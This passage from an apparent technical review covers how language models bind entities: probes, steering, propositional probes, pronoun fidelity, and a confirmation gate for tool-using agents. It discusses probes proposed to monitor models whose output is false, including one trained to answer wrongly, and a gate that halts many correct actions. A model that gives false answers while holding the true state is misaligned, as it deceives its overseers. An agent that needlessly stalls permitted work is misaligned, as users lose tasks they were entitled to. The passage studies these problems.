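| DeepSeek-Coder-6.7B | 24.7 | 28.7 | 10 | 14 | 18 |
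| OLMo-2-7B-Instruct | 88.7 | 90.7 | 38 | 3 | 100 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 89.0 | 89.7 | 52 | 6 | 100 |

The models lost between 3% and 36% of their right answers, because the probe sometimes misread a pairing that the model had got right. This cost grows with the model's accuracy:

accuracy after = accuracy before × share kept + error rate before × share repaired

The correction fixed about six of Qwen2.5-14B's wrong answers in every 100 texts and made about five of its right answers wrong. If a model started at 95% accuracy and the correction fixed and introduced errors at the same rates as in Pythia-1.4B, the model that benefited most, its accuracy would fall to about 92%. For a strong model, it would therefore be safer to treat the disagreement as a reason to check the answer than to change the answer automatically.

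A random push of the same size repaired only 2% to 18% of the wrong answers, so the direction matters. The last column of the table shows the repair rate when the push was aimed at the correct answer. In Qwen2.5-1.5B this rate was 94%, so the main problem was the probe's reading. In DeepSeek-Coder-6.7B it was only 18%, so changing this layer had little influence on the answer. A stronger push didn't help there, and at four times the strength the model kept only 46% of its right answers.

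The push may not have restored the pairing between the noun and its task. It is built from the average vectors for two answers, so it may only make one word more likely and the other less likely. Someone who trusted the probe could get the same benefit by using its reading in place of the model's answer. The experiment is more useful as a causal test, since it shows that the information at this layer can change the model's answer. It is still unknown why the model didn't use that information without the push. Ravulapalli and colleagues found that the output was at least as sensitive to the relevant direction on wrong answers as on right ones.

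The paper cites two earlier studies, one on a clinical task, in which steering failed to correct errors that probes had detected. In a separate replication with a fixed layer and strength, the paper's own method repaired 24.5% to 59.3% of the errors in four Pythia models, but at most 18.9% in four small models from other families.

### Pairings that change

The probes also did badly when a later instruction overwrote a pairing or when a pairing held only in a stated part of the text. On Pythia-1.4B's errors, they were right 30.7% and 28.4% of the time in these two cases, which is close to guessing for that test. Explaining the overwriting rule in the prompt didn't help the model.

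Tang and colleagues' work on boxes suggests a possible reason. If a model gathers the relevant facts only when it reaches the question, and gathers them wrongly, there may be no correct pairing for a probe to find. When the cause of an error is known, a more specific repair is possible. Tang and colleagues cancelled the mark that makes a model treat an object as removed from every box, which partly fixed the errors that the mark caused.

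### Putting the pairing back into the prompt

One can also write the probe's reading into the text before the question, instead of changing a vector. Ravulapalli and colleagues raised accuracy by an average of 20.5 points across six models this way. Restating a wrong task in the same format lowered accuracy by 9.6 points, so the gain depended on the reminder's content. Restating the pairing every time lowered OLMo-2-7B-Instruct's accuracy from 94.1% to 88.8%. Restating it only when the detector found a disagreement reduced this loss but didn't eliminate it.

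The largest gain, DeepSeek-Coder-6.7B's rise from 27.9% to 68.7%, is puzzling because its probe was right on only 13.8% of the model's errors in the main experiment, too few to supply enough correct reminders. Both experiments supposedly used eight pairs and 64 distracting tokens, but Qwen2.5-7B started at 57.1% in one and 76.1% in the other, so the texts or the scoring must have differed. The team didn't keep individual answers from the prompt experiment, so the discrepancy is hard to resolve.

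### Reading a whole list of facts

These probes read one answer after the model has processed a question. In *Monitoring Latent World States in Language Models with Propositional Probes*, Feng, Russell and Steinhardt (2024) instead extract a list of facts, such as LivesIn(Alice, Laos), from the model's vectors for the text itself. The facts look like logical formulas, but extracting them doesn't require fine-tuning the model to write logic.

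The approach goes back to Li, Nye and Andreas, who fine-tuned two older models, BART and T5, on texts about beakers of coloured liquid and on text adventure games. A probe then judged whether proposed facts about each object were true. For T5, the probe got every fact right for 75.5% of the beakers and 96.9% of the objects in the games, compared with 64.9% and 74.5% for the same kind of probe on an untrained network. The T5 probe got every fact right for only 14.3% of whole situations in the beaker texts and 53.8% in the games.

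T5 also used the information that the probe read. Li and colleagues took a text in which the first beaker had been emptied and replaced the vectors describing the second beaker with vectors from a text in which the second beaker was empty. The share of T5's next instructions that made sense if both beakers were empty rose from 37.9% to 75.4%.

A probe that judges complete facts has to consider every combination. With the 60 names, 16 countries, 41 foods and 14 occupations that Feng, Russell and Steinhardt used, there are 4,260 possible facts. Their propositional probes avoid this by reading the words first and pairing them afterwards:

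1. Four probes check each token for a name, country, food or occupation. Each reports the word whose direction best matches the vector, or nothing if no match is strong enough.
2. For each country, food or occupation found, the method compares its vector with the vector at each name. It uses only the directions that carry the binding IDs, and pairs the word with the name that matches best.

The difficult part was finding those directions. The team took texts about two people and moved their binding IDs to the midpoint between them, so the model could only guess who lived where. They then calculated how small changes x at a name and y at a country would together affect the probability of the right answer, F(x, y):

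H = ∂²F / ∂x∂y

A large entry in the matrix H means two changes restore the pairing when made together. The 50 strongest of 5,120 directions were enough to exchange two people's pairings without changing the words. With 50 random directions instead, the probes never got a complete list right.

The model was the instruction-tuned Tulu-2-13b. Each text contained six facts about two people. The probes learned only from simple templates, and the table shows the percentage of texts for which they got all six facts right:

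| Text | Asking the model | Reading its vectors |
|---|---|---|
| Simple templates | 100 | 97 |
| Short stories | 93 | 55 |
| Spanish translations of the stories | 40 | 26 |
| Templates, told to answer the opposite | 7 | 98 |
| Short stories, told to answer the opposite | 4 | 55 |
| Spanish stories, told to answer the opposite | 6 | 24 |
| Spanish stories, model trained to answer them wrongly | 0 | 9 |

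Asking the model works better than using the probes in ordinary conditions, but the probes do better when something distorts the model's answers. The rows in which the model obeys an instruction to say the opposite don't measure the repair of wrong pairings, because the model hasn't confused anyone's country. They do show that the right pairings can remain readable when the output is false, which is why the team proposes such probes for monitoring. The 9% in the last row understates how much the probes got right, because one wrong fact makes the whole list count as wrong. On a measure that gives credit for partly correct lists (facts in both the predicted and correct lists divided by facts in either), the probes scored 0.68 in that row and the model's answers scored 0.

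The probes also make mistakes when a text gives the countries in the opposite order to the names, as in "Alice and Bob are friends. The latter lives in Peru, the former in Laos". They got both countries right in 44% of such texts, compared with 25% for random pairing and 0% for matching by order. Most of the errors assigned both countries to the same person. Requiring one country per person raised the score to 76%, but that rule would be wrong for a text in which two people live in the same country. With three people, the comparison was also unreliable at distinguishing the second from the third.

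The method is also limited because it infers the relation from the kind of word. It treats any country as the place where someone lives, so it couldn't handle a text that also says where people were born. The grid of objects and relations that Dai and colleagues found might supply the missing information.

### When a stereotype competes with the text

Feng and colleagues also tested texts that contradict a stereotype. One puts a nurse in Singapore and a CEO in Canada, then states that the person in Singapore is male and the person in Canada is female. A model asked for the CEO's gender should answer "female", but the stereotype favours "male".

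The team compared the model's answers with a reading of its vectors, which checked whether "CEO" was more strongly bound to "male" or "female". Both were more accurate when the text agreed with the stereotype, but the reading was much less biased. So the stereotype seems to affect the model both when it forms the pairing and when it answers, and reading the vectors can avoid only the second effect. The paper's abstract overstates the result by including gender bias among the cases in which the extracted facts stay faithful to the text.

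*A Mechanistic Understanding of Pronoun Fidelity in LLMs* (Trinley, Alabi and colleagues, 2026) examines this competition in ten newer models from the Llama 3.1, Gemma 2, Qwen2.5 and OLMo 2 families. Its texts use "they" for a technician, then "she" for a customer, then leave a blank where the technician's pronoun belongs. The correct answer is "they", but the most recent pronoun is "she" and the stereotypical pronoun for a technician is "he". Earlier work found that adding one sentence about another person reduced models' accuracy by 34% on texts that people almost never get wrong.

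They combined the three influences in a formula like the one in *Mixing Mechanisms*:

score(pronoun) = w₁ · [stated] + w₂ · [most recent] + w₃ · [stereotypical]

The brackets are again 1 or 0, and the last two weights can differ from pronoun to pronoun. The similarity between the resulting probabilities and the models' own ranged from 0.915 to 0.995. Leaving out the stated pairing lowered the similarity by at most 0.024, and sometimes raised it. Leaving out both recency and stereotype usually lowered it the most. Trinley and colleagues conclude that these two influences account for most of the models' behaviour.

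The measure is lenient, however, because a formula that used only the stereotype or only the most recent pronoun still had a similarity above 0.85 in every model. The probabilities also come from runs in which the researchers replaced some of the model's vectors, so the weights may differ in ordinary use.

Trinley and colleagues' tests of attention heads suggest why the stereotype would be hard to remove. When they switched off 11 heads that carried the technician's pronoun in OLMo-2-1B, accuracy fell from 94% to 16%, while switching off 11 random heads lowered it by only seven points. They think the stereotype affects the answer through the same heads as the stated pairing, in which case disabling them would remove both. They also report that switching off one head linked to copying recent pronouns raised Qwen2.5-7B's accuracy from 46% to 90%. That test used only 50 texts. It is also unclear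 why copying the most recent pronoun less would help, since that pronoun is the right one in the published example.

### Checks that need no access to the vectors

Reading or pushing a vector requires access to the model's internals, which users of a commercial model normally don't have. They can still calculate entropy if the service provides output probabilities, or ask the same question several times and check whether the answers agree. The probe's advantage over entropy is uncertain, so these users may be able to detect errors nearly as well without it. They could also ask about each pairing separately and put the answers into the prompt before the main question. Ravulapalli and colleagues didn't test this version, and their control suggests that a wrong answer about a pairing would make the final answer worse.

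Software can also check the target of an action before allowing the model to carry it out. Suresh Babu and Indukuri (2026), in *Entity Binding Failures in Tool-Augmented Agents*, tested models that could send emails, move meetings, delete documents and update records. An agent told to email Alex might correctly choose the email tool but write to the wrong Alex. The agent has to match a word with a record outside the text, and the instruction may not contain enough information to do so, which makes this error different from mixing up two colours in a sentence.

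One study gave 60 tasks to five models, including Claude Opus and Llama 3.3 70B. The models always chose the right tool, but under the four methods that required them to act, they chose the wrong person, document or other target in 24% to 26% of runs. Listing the possible targets for the model didn't help.

The study then added a gate between choosing a tool and using it. The gate identifies what the tool needs, such as a recipient, and finds the candidates. It lets the action go ahead only if the best candidate's score is high enough and far enough above the second best:

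score(best) > τ and score(best) − score(second) > δ

Suppose τ is 0.7 and δ is 0.2. If one Alex scores 0.85 and another 0.80, the top score is above τ, but the gap of 0.05 is smaller than δ, so the agent asks which Alex the user means. A stricter version also requires the agent to record its evidence for the choice, such as an email address or a date. In the experiment, the models compared the candidates by following a prompt, without a separately trained scoring system, so the method works with models that users can access only through an interface.

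Both versions eliminated actions on the wrong target, but the agents completed far fewer tasks:

| Method | Wrong target | Task completed | Asked or held back |
|---|---|---|---|
| Act directly | 26.0% | 74.0% | 0.0% |
| Gate | 0.0% | 31.7% | 68.3% |
| Gate with recorded evidence | 0.0% | 26.0% | 74.0% |

Compared with acting directly, the simpler gate prevented 26 wrong actions in every 100 runs and held back about 42 right ones. Suresh Babu and Indukuri report that it never asked an unnecessary question, but they counted a question as unnecessary only if the task had a single plausible target. Agents that acted directly made no errors on tasks with similar document versions, similar customer accounts or near-duplicate records, so many of the gate's interruptions on those tasks were unnecessary.

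The 26% also depends heavily on the choice of tasks. The published rates imply that about a third of the wrong actions came from five tasks with no identifiable target, where an agent that has to act can't succeed. Another half came from calendar tasks, which every model got wrong every time when acting directly, typically by moving an internal meeting about a launch instead of the launch. Even a gate this cautious may be worth having for an irreversible action such as deleting a document, but a lower threshold would make more sense for reading or drafting. The study ended each run when the agent asked its question, so the completion rates exclude tasks it could have finished after the user replied.
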